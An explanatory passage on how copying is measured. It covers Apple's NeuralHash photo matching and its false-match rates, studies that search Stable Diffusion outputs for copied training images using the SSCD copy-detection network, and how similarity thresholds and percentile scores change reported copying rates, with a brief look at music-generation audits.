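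Apple reported three false matches in a test on 100 million innocent photographs. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million when it set the minimum number of matches needed to flag a user. At that rate, if one match were enough, the system would flag about 1% of innocent users with 10,000 photographs each. With a minimum of 30 matches and independent errors, even an innocent user with five million photographs would have only about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of being flagged.

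However, errors may not be independent. Thirty nearly identical photographs of one scene could all produce the same false match, unless the system counted them as one. Requiring a minimum number of matches also lets through anyone who stays below it. That might be acceptable for finding people with large collections, but a generator causes harm by releasing even one copy of a protected picture.

Outsiders could test NeuralHash because Apple had included it in its phone software. Brad Dwyer of the computer-vision company Roboflow compared about 1.4 million ImageNet pictures with one another and found two pairs of visibly different images with identical hashes, which is two accidental matches in about a trillion comparisons.

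Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Many critics worried less about false matches than that a government could press Apple to add political images to the library. A low error rate wouldn't remove this risk, because correctly matching a user's photograph of a protest would still harm the user.

### Searching for copied training images

Outside researchers have done much of the measuring of copied training images. In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues searched for the closest training image to each output. They compared several encoders and used the copy-detection network SSCD for much of the search.

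Somepalli and colleagues also measured how similar each training image was to its closest match among the other training images. This baseline is useful because some collections are full of near-duplicates. If generated images score no higher than training images do against each other, a high score may only mean that the collection's images look alike. By contrast, generators trained on just 300 or 3,000 celebrity faces blatantly copied their training images.

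The researchers then tested Stable Diffusion, a generator with a far larger training set, on 9,000 captions from its training data. About 1.88% of the resulting images had a similarity score above 0.5 with at least one training image. The search covered 12 million training images, a small part of the total, so it could have missed many copies.

Captions from the training data make copying more likely, so a follow-up study, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), used images that real users had requested. About 1,200 images, or 1.2%, scored above 0.5, which implies a sample of about 100,000. The researchers considered this an underestimate of copying because SSCD was unlikely to find every copy. But some of the 1,200 were false matches that scored highly only because the generated image had a simple texture. Since the count probably misses some copies and includes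 some false matches, 1.2% is not a reliable estimate of copying.

The threshold largely determines the result. Suppose 1% of a generator's pictures are copies, and the SSCD scores of copies and of other pictures each follow a bell curve. The copies' scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15, while the other pictures' scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Threshold | Copies found | Reported copying rate | Share of matches that are copies |
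|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 91% | 3.2% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.9% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.5% | 99% |

The same generator appears to copy six times as often at a threshold of 0.4 as at 0.6. At 0.5 the reported rate is close to the true 1%, but only because missed copies and false matches nearly cancel. An audit should therefore report results at several thresholds and have people inspect a sample of pictures above and below each threshold.

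Copying can also be reported as a score instead of a rate. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) uses the SSCD score that 95% of the comparisons fall below, so a higher value indicates more copying. This avoids choosing a similarity threshold, but the choice of 95% can matter just as much. Suppose 4% of generator A's pictures are exact copies that score 1.0, 6% of generator B's are loose resemblances that score 0.55, and all the other pictures score 0.2. The reported score is then 0.2 for A and 0.55 for B, so B looks worse and A's exact copies don't affect the result.

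The same choice arises in audits of music. When Google researchers gave their generator MusicLM the openings of training recordings in 2023, it almost never continued them exactly, but about 1% of the continuations were approximate matches. In 2024, Batlle-Roca and colleagues inserted copied material into songs and tested five similarity measures on them. *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics on Raw Audio* reports that their method could detect exact copying when it made up more than 10% of a sample. In a three-minute song, 10% is 18 seconds, which is much longer than many recognisable riffs.
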